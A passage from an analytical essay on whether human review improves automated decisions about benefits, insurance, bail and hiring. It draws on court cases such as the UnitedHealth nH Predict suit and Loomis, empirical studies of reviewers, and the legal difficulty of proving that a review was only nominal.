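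Patients must normally complete all four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge excused them because, if the allegations were true, completing the appeals would have been futile. The judge also considered the harm irreparable, since patients who had to give up treatment allegedly got worse or died, and later payment could not undo that. The same reasoning applies to other reviews after the decision, which can repay the cleaner's lost benefit but can't restore the health of someone who went without care.

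The judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs pursue UnitedHealth for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. As in the Cigna case, patients could sue over the lack of human judgement because the insurer had promised it.

UnitedHealth rejects the accusation and says that medical directors, not AI, make the decisions (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). Its description of the tool's role seems to have shifted. According to the 2025 ruling, the company denied any use of nH Predict. By 2026 it was arguing that it had not used the tool before July 2019 and that the tool did not make coverage decisions.

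The court has not yet decided whether that is true, but its *Order* (2026) of 9 March required UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. These include material on how nH Predict works, whether naviHealth designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and what the company's internal AI Review Board did to oversee it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase does not show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

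A trial is still at least a year away. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients, and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved some dates to give the plaintiffs more time for their expert evidence, and let UnitedHealth add a defence. The plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, as *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) explains. The new defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

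### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

The best-known number in the case is nH Predict's supposed error rate of 90%. It comes from the complaint, which says that about 90% of the denials that patients challenged were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure does not measure the error rate for the other 99.8%.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 10,000 of them wrong. Of the people it has wronged, 2% appeal, which makes 200 appeals. If 80% of these succeed, the agency corrects 160 errors. The other 9,840 remain. In general:

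share of errors corrected = share of wronged people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Here that is 2% × 80% = 1.6%.

If nobody else appeals, a critic of this agency could call the system 80% wrong because 80% of appeals succeed. The agency could reply that the system is 99.84% accurate, since only 160 of its 100,000 decisions were overturned. Both would be using correct figures, but their conclusions would be far from the true error rate of 10%.

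The success rate also changes with who appeals. If another 100 people appeal against correct decisions and lose, the rate falls from 80% to 53% (160 out of 300), although the agency has made as many mistakes as before and corrected the same number. People with a strong case and good records are probably more likely to appeal, so success rates will often exaggerate the error rate. But the people with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal.

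Better reviewers would hardly help this agency. If they recognised every error that reached them, they would correct 200 errors instead of 160. If 10% of the wronged people appealed, the current reviewers would correct 800.

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to the share of denials that were wrong. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. If we take 80% and count every successful appeal as a wrong denial, at least 9.6% of all the denials were wrong. If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, the share would be 97.6%. The appeal results don't show where in this range the true share falls, and even the lower figure may overstate insurers' mistakes, because some appeals succeed only after a doctor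 sends in missing paperwork.

In Michigan, people won 92% of appeals, which happened to be close to the 93% error rate that the later review found for the computer's own findings. As an estimate for findings that involved staff, 92% would have been almost double the reversal rate. Nobody could have known how closely the appeals matched either rate until the agency reviewed cases that people had not appealed.

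### The right to an explanation

European law gives people a right to know how an automated decision was made, to make it easier to object. The CJEU explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it.

When CK asked for an explanation, the credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it provided suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone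 contract for that long.

According to the CJEU, the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how they led to the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The CJEU suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

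The judges linked this right to the rights to express a view and contest the decision, which people can't use properly if they don't know the reasons. They also ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

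The cleaner should ask for her own data as well as an explanation of the logic, because the explanation might not reveal the duplicated month. She would find it by using a related right that the judgment also mentions, the right to see her data and check that they are correct.

The right to an explanation covers a decision only if it was solely automated. The office could therefore refuse to explain its decision if her caseworker really took part, unless she can show that the score was decisive, as it was in SCHUFA.

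In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on how to apply the ruling, and invited comments until 26 May. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation. Organisations should always provide a general explanation, usually before the decision, of the types of data they use and how much each factor counts. On request, they should also provide a personal explanation of the data, weights and any intermediate scores behind that individual's result. The draft recommends starting with a short overview that includes the person's rights, and offering more detail to those who want it.

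The authority cites an Amsterdam court that objected to vague words such as "may" and "possibly". The authority's example of a bad explanation, quoted by PPC Land, is telling a loan applicant that they "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". A good explanation would be that the amount requested had the most influence on the refusal.

The draft sets stricter requirements for systems that nobody can explain. Before using an opaque model, an organisation must find out whether it will be able to explain the decisions. It can't just ask a language model for its reasons, because the answer would justify the result without describing how the system produced it. The authority also cites a study which found that no existing technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. If so, some organisations will have to choose a simpler model, which seems reasonable when the decisions are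 about people's loans or benefits.

A specific explanation can matter a great deal. When a Finnish man asked why his loan application had been automatically rejected, he discovered that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A human reviewer who saw only his finances might never have found this out.

But he had to ask, and an organisation normally has one month to respond to such a request, or three if the case is complex. If the cleaner had only 30 days to appeal, as people in Michigan did, her deadline could pass before the explanation arrived. Sending the personal explanation with the refusal would prevent this, but under the Dutch draft, organisations are expected to provide it only on request.

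## When human review improves decisions and when it worsens them

If the cleaner objects in time, an official who has her payslips, enough time and full authority can reopen the file and correct the refusal. But the official can also change a decision that the software got right. Review makes decisions more accurate overall only if officials correct more errors than they introduce.

### The condition for fewer errors

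Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

h × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 10% of them wrong. Human reviewers then correct 30% of the errors but wrongly change 5% of the correct decisions. They fix 30 of the 100 wrong decisions and make 45 of the 900 right ones wrong, so their review raises the number of errors from 100 to 115.

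The reviewers lose ground because the software produces nine correct results for every wrong one. To break even, they would have to be nine times as likely to change a wrong result as a correct one. This gets harder as the software improves:

| System's error rate | h must be more than this many times f |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

A review procedure that improved a poor system's decisions can make decisions worse after the supplier improves the system, even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

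The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. Suppose the software recommended refusing all 1,000 claims, and human review corrects 30 wrong refusals but introduces 45 wrong payments. If a wrong refusal is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a wrong payment, the review is worth having despite the 15 extra errors. A ratio that high seems plausible when people can lose their homes because of a refusal.

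### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can resist a wrong score comes from the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that uses administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care or be reported again. If the estimated risk of foster care is high enough, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

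After the launch, a technical fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. The fault gave researchers a rare opportunity, because they could not ethically show workers false scores about real children on purpose.

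The workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but to only about 30% of the others. These choices seem to have been sensible, since the investigators offered services to more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others.

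Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They chose to investigate 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of those labelled by mistake. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels were wrong. The workers would then have closed 43 of the wrongly labelled cases and 297 of the correctly labelled ones without investigation. If all 297 closures were mistakes, the workers would have done far more harm than good. But a correct label only means that the family's records indicate a high risk. A worker might close the case because the caller's concern was trivial or because a colleague had visited the week before. The study shows that workers could partly tell wrong scores from right ones, but not how often they were mistaken when they departed from a correct score.

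De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still hear the caller and look up the original records, which contained the correct information. The workers had also learned to do the job without a score. Staff who have always had a score might not do as well.

The workers also made the county's decisions less racially unequal than the tool alone would have. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, calculated that the tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool sent investigators to 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap had been 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool, so the workers mainly stopped the tool from making an existing disparity worse.

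This analysis repeated the team's earlier one with corrected data from the county, and one result reversed. The original analysis found the tool alone 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but the new one found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy. The smaller racial gap is well supported, but nobody knows whether it came from better decisions about individual children.

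### A randomised trial in child protection

In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a similar tool in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a score based on the family's history with child protection. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose teams could consult the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams ordered no more investigations overall.

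The teams with the tool seem to have become better at recognising which families did not need a visit, and they mentioned custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. They were no more likely than teams without the tool to investigate high-scoring children, so the benefit did not come from obeying the score. Nearly all of it came from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together old records, leaving them more attention for the new report.

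This result compares social workers with and without the tool. To assess human oversight, we need to compare a tool that people oversee with one that decides alone. The researchers could not legally let the software decide, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the software, children did slightly better under the teams, but the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the software alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign that this would have protected them better. The trial provides strong evidence that a score can help social workers, but its evidence that human review improves on the score alone is weaker.

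### False alarms about airline passengers

Human review can correct many errors when software searches for a few offenders among millions of innocent people, because most of its alarms will be false. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passenger records to a national unit, whose software compares them with police databases and preset risk criteria. An official must review each match before the unit passes it to other authorities.

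The CJEU examined this system in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) in June 2022, and noted that individual review in 2018 and 2019 had found at least five out of six matches to be wrong. With five wrong matches for every right one, the condition is easy to meet, because officials reduce the number of errors as long as they are more than a fifth as likely to reject a wrong match as a right one.

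Still, the figure is based on the officials' own judgement of which matches were wrong, so it cannot show how many real suspects they let go. The officials also see only the matches, so they cannot catch anyone the software missed.

The Court required member states to give officials clear rules and objective criteria for checking a match, including whether it is discriminatory. The units must document the review so that others can check its lawfulness, and the official's conclusion takes priority over the software's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the selection criteria without human intervention, because nobody might be able to explain why such a system had selected a passenger, which would make the match hard to review or challenge in court.

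### Danish recruiters who kept searching

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI model has given them a list of 100 recommended candidates before they search. They can choose from the list and then search for more people, or ignore it and only search.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared women's chance of selection with men's across 58,765 vacancies. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to be selected than men.

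| How the candidates were chosen | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI model's top recommendations, without a recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters choosing from the model's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list and searched | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and also searched | 0.854 |

When recruiters chose from the model's list, their selection was more equal than the list itself, but slightly less equal than when they ignored the list. The combination had the best result because of the candidates recruiters later found in their own searches, for whom the ratio was 0.876. This suggests that a reviewer who can only accept or reject the software's suggestions may be less effective than one who can look beyond them. It may also help explain why the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment, who could only choose between two applicants, did not cancel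 out the system's bias.

The comparison was not randomised. Recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so differences between jobs could account for part of the result. The ratio also compares the selected candidates with everyone available in the database, whether or not they were qualified, and Jobindex does not know whom employers eventually hired. But candidates responded positively at least as often when the selection was more equal, so fairer selection does not seem to have made the matches less relevant.

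### Judges who depart from risk scores

The evidence about American judges is more discouraging. Many courts give them a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another offence. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin relied on judges' freedom to depart from the score, but that freedom protects defendants only if judges use it in the right cases.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large American city. Judges there overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, which published the paper.

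A lenient judge releases more people who later miss court or are arrested again, even if the judge is good at predicting who will. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 70% to release. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this by comparing stricter judges with more lenient ones.

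The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, puts the number of judges at 62, so the remaining 10%, who beat the algorithm, were only about six people.

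The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and they overreacted to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they became more likely to jail unrelated defendants with low scores.

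Judges can also introduce discrimination when they override recommendations. Kentucky introduced risk scores partly to get more defendants released before trial. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations, but it rose by only 4. The economist Alex Albright found that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the racial gap. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

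The Kentucky judges did take some account of the tool. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. If someone the judge releases then commits a crime, the judge can presumably point to the recommendation.

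Whether an override is a mistake also depends on what the judge is trying to achieve. Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, and young offenders tended to get high ones. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges resist such tools, notes that following the recommendations would have meant longer sentences for young people, but judges systematically departed from them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment after the scores were introduced, and attribute this to the judges' departures. Leniency towards the young was an error if the only goal is to prevent reoffending. But many people think young offenders are less to blame for what they do, and a judge who shortens a sentence for that reason has not made a prediction error. Virginia judges who departed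 from the recommendations also tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, which is much harder to defend.

Human judgement did better in one court's trial of a risk score. In this first randomised field trial of such a score, which covered 1,891 cases, access to the score made no significant difference to the number of errors, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The court followed the score's recommendations about 70% of the time. However, when researchers compared the score alone with unaided human decisions, they found that the score would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often. Grimon and Mills point out that an earlier analysis of the trial covered only one judge. Even so, the trial suggests that a reviewer who would make a good algorithm worse may still improve on a bad one.

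### What successful reviewers have in common

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and to worsen results when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

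The AI systems in those experiments are now old, so the averages may not apply to current ones. But if the general pattern still holds, human reviewers will find it harder to improve on AI decisions as the systems get better. The error rates in the table above are consistent with this.

A reviewer can still add information the system does not have. The hotline workers in Allegheny County heard the caller, and the Danish recruiters could search the rest of the database. In the randomised trial, the agency had deliberately limited the score to family history, so the social workers knew that it was their job to assess the new report. Grimon and Mills think this division of labour helped the social workers succeed.

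Extra information is not enough, because all the judges in the bail study had it and most used it badly. A reviewer must also be able to tell which facts matter, and people who predict behaviour get little chance to learn this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people in one laboratory study predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm, but they were told after each guess whether they were right. Participants in studies without immediate feedback did considerably worse. Judges can find out when someone they released fails to appear, but they never learn what a jailed defendant would have done.

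Review should therefore work better when reviewers check a fact than when they forecast behaviour. The cleaner's caseworker can see that one month appears twice without predicting anything. If comparing the records with payslips catches 80% of the software's errors and spoils only 1% of its correct results, it reduces errors overall when the software is wrong in more than about 1.2% of cases. The weaker reviewers in the first example, who caught 30% and spoiled 5%, would reduce errors only if the software were wrong in more than about 14% of cases.

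Software can also make such checks easier. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues developed an assistant for a court in Los Angeles (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). The court can grant a creditor's claim by default if the alleged debtor does not respond, but staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements, with about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 claims that had been granted and found that the court should have refused 4% outright and reduced the amount in another 10%.

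The assistant examines each requirement and quotes the passages in the file that support its answer. In an experiment with 66 law students, reviews with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. Reviewers can check the quotations against the original document, which is an advantage over the explanations that misled people in earlier experiments. But the students had more time and resources than the court's staff, who might be more tempted to accept an answer without opening the file.

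Working in a group may help too. The social workers in the randomised trial discussed each family together, and larger teams achieved greater improvements on some measures of equality. The agency did not assign team sizes at random, so this is only weak evidence. Having five people discuss every housing benefit claim would be expensive, but an office could do so for the claims its caseworkers find most difficult.

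### Is there a right to a human decision?

Removing reviewers who cause more errors than they correct would make an office's decisions more accurate, but *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that people may also value human decisions for moral reasons or consider them more legitimate. The legal scholar Aziz Huq and the computer scientist Reuben Binns have reached different conclusions about how strong these reasons are.

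In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to have a person decide: greater accuracy, people's interest in participating and receiving reasons, the state's duty to treat them as individuals, and the wider harm that machine decisions may cause. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right, and would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". For the cleaner, this would mean a right to software that does not count her wages twice, which would have helped her more than a caseworker who failed to notice the error.

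This position is a strong objection to the argument from participation. An office could invite the cleaner to explain her situation, record her evidence and give her reasons for the decision even if software made the final calculation, and a human official can ignore everything she says.

Binns argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* that human judgement is necessary for individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits. A statistical model generalises from earlier cases. With more data, it can compare a person with others who are more similar, but its output is still based on what happened to those others. A human decision-maker can recognise a good reason for an exception even if the rules do not mention it, as when a teacher learns that a failing student has siblings to care for.

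One objection is that people generalise as well. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites research by Dhami and Ayton, who found that decision trees with only a few factors could accurately model bail decisions in Britain. If a magistrate looks at two facts and ignores the rest, the defendant gets a human decision but little individual attention. Binns's argument can survive this objection, because a person can at least consider an unusual circumstance. But it then supports a right to have someone actually consider the case, which nominal review does not satisfy.

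Evidence on public opinion is also mixed. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, but Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which employees thought AI systems would assess their performance more fairly than the average manager. People may care more about whether they expect a fair hearing than about who decides.

Huq and Binns disagree less than they first seem to, since Huq rejects a *general* right to a human decision and Binns's argument is strongest for decisions that require moral judgement. Green similarly accepts that a general right may be unwise but holds that ethical and contextual decisions need a person. This seems right. Whether the cleaner earned a month's wages once or twice is a question of fact, so human review of it should be justified only if it is shown to reduce errors. That test is harder to apply to the question of whether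 an unusual hardship justifies an exception, which may have no agreed correct answer, so it is unclear what would count as an error.

Many real decisions contain both kinds of question, however, and the value of a human decision then has to be weighed against the errors it adds. In the example at the start, all 1,000 claimants got a human decision, and 15 more of them got the wrong result. Anyone who values human judgement for its own sake has to say how many extra errors they would accept for it, and the people who suffer those errors may not agree.

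## Who is answerable when human review was nominal

Suppose the cleaner loses her flat because her caseworker approved the refusal without opening the payslips. The supplier, the city and the caseworker can each say someone else was responsible. The supplier says its software only makes recommendations. The city says a trained official made the decision. The caseworker says forty seconds per file left no time to check anything.

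### A promise that makes doubtful software acceptable

Green argues that oversight rules tend to produce this result. The argument has four steps:

1. A public body wants to use software that critics consider inaccurate, biased or too rigid.
2. It promises that a person will make or check the decisions, and on that condition lawmakers, courts or the public accept the software.
3. The human check fails.
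4. Blame for the harm falls on the front-line worker, which shields the agency that chose the software and the vendor that sold it.

Green illustrates the promise with the Austrian employment service, which praised its model as objective and precise but called it only a "second opinion" when people worried about its limits. Both descriptions can be true, since even a precise model can benefit from a human check. But the agency is being evasive if it mentions the check to avoid questions about how often the model is wrong.

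Human review sometimes works. The hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores, and the Danish recruiters chose more equally than their software did. The claim that review fails therefore has to be argued system by system. But an agency that relies on human review to justify its software should be the one to show that the review works.

Green adds that even effective reviewers would legitimise unjust tools, because critics would find it harder to argue that police should not use face recognition at all. This argument will persuade only people who think a tool is unjust even when it is accurate. Few people would object to benefits software that calculates income correctly, so effective review of it would be an improvement.

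### Courts that relied on the judge's discretion

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

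Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS's developer treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check how it had produced his scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court pointed out that he could verify the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores, and could argue that the scores were wrong. It accepted that a sentence determined by COMPAS might violate his rights, because the tool predicts how groups behave and cannot identify a particular high-risk person. To prevent this, it expected judges to use their own discretion, just as the state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases.

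The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk and that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population.

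This strongly supports Green's claim about legitimation. The court allowed a tool that nobody had validated in Wisconsin, and whose formula neither the judge nor the defendant could see, because it trusted judges to give the scores the right weight. The warnings include no guidance on how far a judge should discount a score of eight out of ten.

Green also sees a contradiction in the ruling, because judges have no reason to look at scores that may not change any sentence, yet the scores can't improve sentences without changing some. This goes slightly too far, because the court allowed the scores as one relevant factor, and a factor can tip a close case without deciding it alone. The bigger problem is that nobody can easily check how much the scores mattered. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The supreme court concluded that the judge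 had given the scores "little or no weight", although the judge had mentioned them twice when ruling out probation. In the American hiring experiment, advice influenced even people who called it poor, so a judge could sincerely say that the scores made no difference and be mistaken.

Indiana's highest court had used similar reasoning six years earlier. Anthony Malenchik received a six-year sentence, two years of it suspended, after pleading guilty to receiving stolen property and admitting to being a habitual offender. According to the Supreme Court of Indiana's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), he complained that the trial judge had used his scores on assessment questionnaires to justify a harsher sentence. The extracts in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Malenchik v. State* (2010) show that the court barred judges from counting scores as an aggravating circumstance or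 using them to determine the total length of a sentence, but allowed judges to consider them when deciding how the offender serves it. The court left the scores' weight to "the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges".

The length of a sentence is hard to separate from how someone serves it, because the court let judges use the scores when deciding whether to suspend part of a sentence. For someone in Malenchik's position, that could mean four years in prison instead of six. The Wisconsin ruling has a similar weakness. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone, but they may consider it when deciding whether that person can safely live in the community, which is nearly the same question.

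### The person nearest the accident

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the last step of Green's argument. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Uber's software had misidentified her, and its self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver bore some blame, having apparently been streaming a television show. But people are known to lose concentration when they monitor a machine that rarely needs them, and Uber had made the driver its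 last safeguard. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The person nearest to a failure does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation had traced them to the software. Front-line workers are most at risk of being blamed when a dramatic failure is reported before anyone has examined the system.

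Managers can also use software to obscure their own responsibility, which Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call "agency laundering". A city could tell the cleaner that the computer found her income too high while telling a court that a caseworker made the decision.

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person rubber-stamps the results of an otherwise fully automated process. In Wagner's example, software uses airline records and social media data to pick out passengers for a border officer to search. EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to assess a traveller, and police also use the searches to test the software's predictions, so an officer can't easily ignore a prediction. The officer is personally liable for mistakes, but Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

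The example rests partly on Wagner's conversations with people who know the field, and it does not fit every stage of passenger screening. The officials who check matches before passing them on had rejected at least five out of six.

Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation, most of which concern conditions such as time, qualifications and access to information. A less obvious sign is heavy legal liability, because an organisation may have put someone in the process mainly to take the blame. Heavy liability is a warning only when the person has little control, since surgeons also bear it but control what they do.

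### Does blame also mean liability?

Detroit's response to Robert Williams's arrest both supports and limits Green's claim about blame. Green reports that the three companies behind the face recognition system all blamed the investigators. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Both officers deserved criticism because they had not looked for independent evidence. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective had not chosen to buy it.

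Still, the city paid Williams $300,000 and had to change its rules. Michigan paid the people its software had accused of fraud, the Dutch authority fined Uber itself, and the Robodebt inquiry condemned senior officials. Green's claim is therefore more convincing about public blame and discipline than about who pays. Elish similarly limits the idea of a moral crumple zone to perceived responsibility and leaves legal liability aside.

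Defenders of oversight can argue that a named decision-maker at least gives the affected person someone to hold responsible, but this argument works only if the city remains fully responsible after the caseworker signs. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way. A named caseworker can give the cleaner reasons and tell a court that nobody had time to open the payslips, but can't repay her lost benefit or repair the payroll feed. The EDPS warns that adding a human should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

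### Proving that the review was nominal

To hold the city responsible for a nominal review, the cleaner has to find out what the reviewer did in the forty seconds spent on her case. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, she would need to show that the score was decisive or that nobody with the power to change it had really considered her case. In Wisconsin, a defendant must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that a judge relied on an improper factor. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision.

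The city or its supplier holds most of the useful evidence, and there is a plausible answer to each item:

| Evidence | What it could show | What the city could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps for her file | The caseworker approved the refusal after forty seconds | The caseworker had read the file earlier |
| Override records for all files | Caseworkers almost never departed from the score | The score was almost always right |
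| The screen as the caseworker saw it | It did not display the payslips | The caseworker could have opened them |
| Workload targets and instructions | Nobody could have checked every file properly | Staff could ask for more time |

These records would be much more convincing together than separately, but she has no general right to see them all. The GDPR entitles her to a copy of her own data, including the score. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the CJEU ruled that people can also learn when and why staff consulted their data, though usually not which employees did so. She might therefore learn that nobody opened her payslips, if the city's system records when files are opened. She would not get the override records, because they concern other people's cases.

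If she asks for an explanation, she might, like the Uber drivers, have to prove that her review was nominal before she could get the information that would help her prove it. She could instead complain to the data protection authority, which can demand records that she can't. She could also ask a court to follow the Amsterdam judges and expect the city to substantiate its account. The GDPR supports that approach because it requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

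Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem by giving people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them, even if a human made the decision. But she probably can't use it until the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. The logs the Act requires may not help much either, because deployers have to keep them for only six months, and they may record what the software did without showing what the caseworker read.

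A proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a breach had caused the harm. The proposal was completely withdrawn, according to the news site AIhub. The EDPS suggests a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This is advice to organisations about how carefully to oversee their software, so it does not shift the burden of proof in court.

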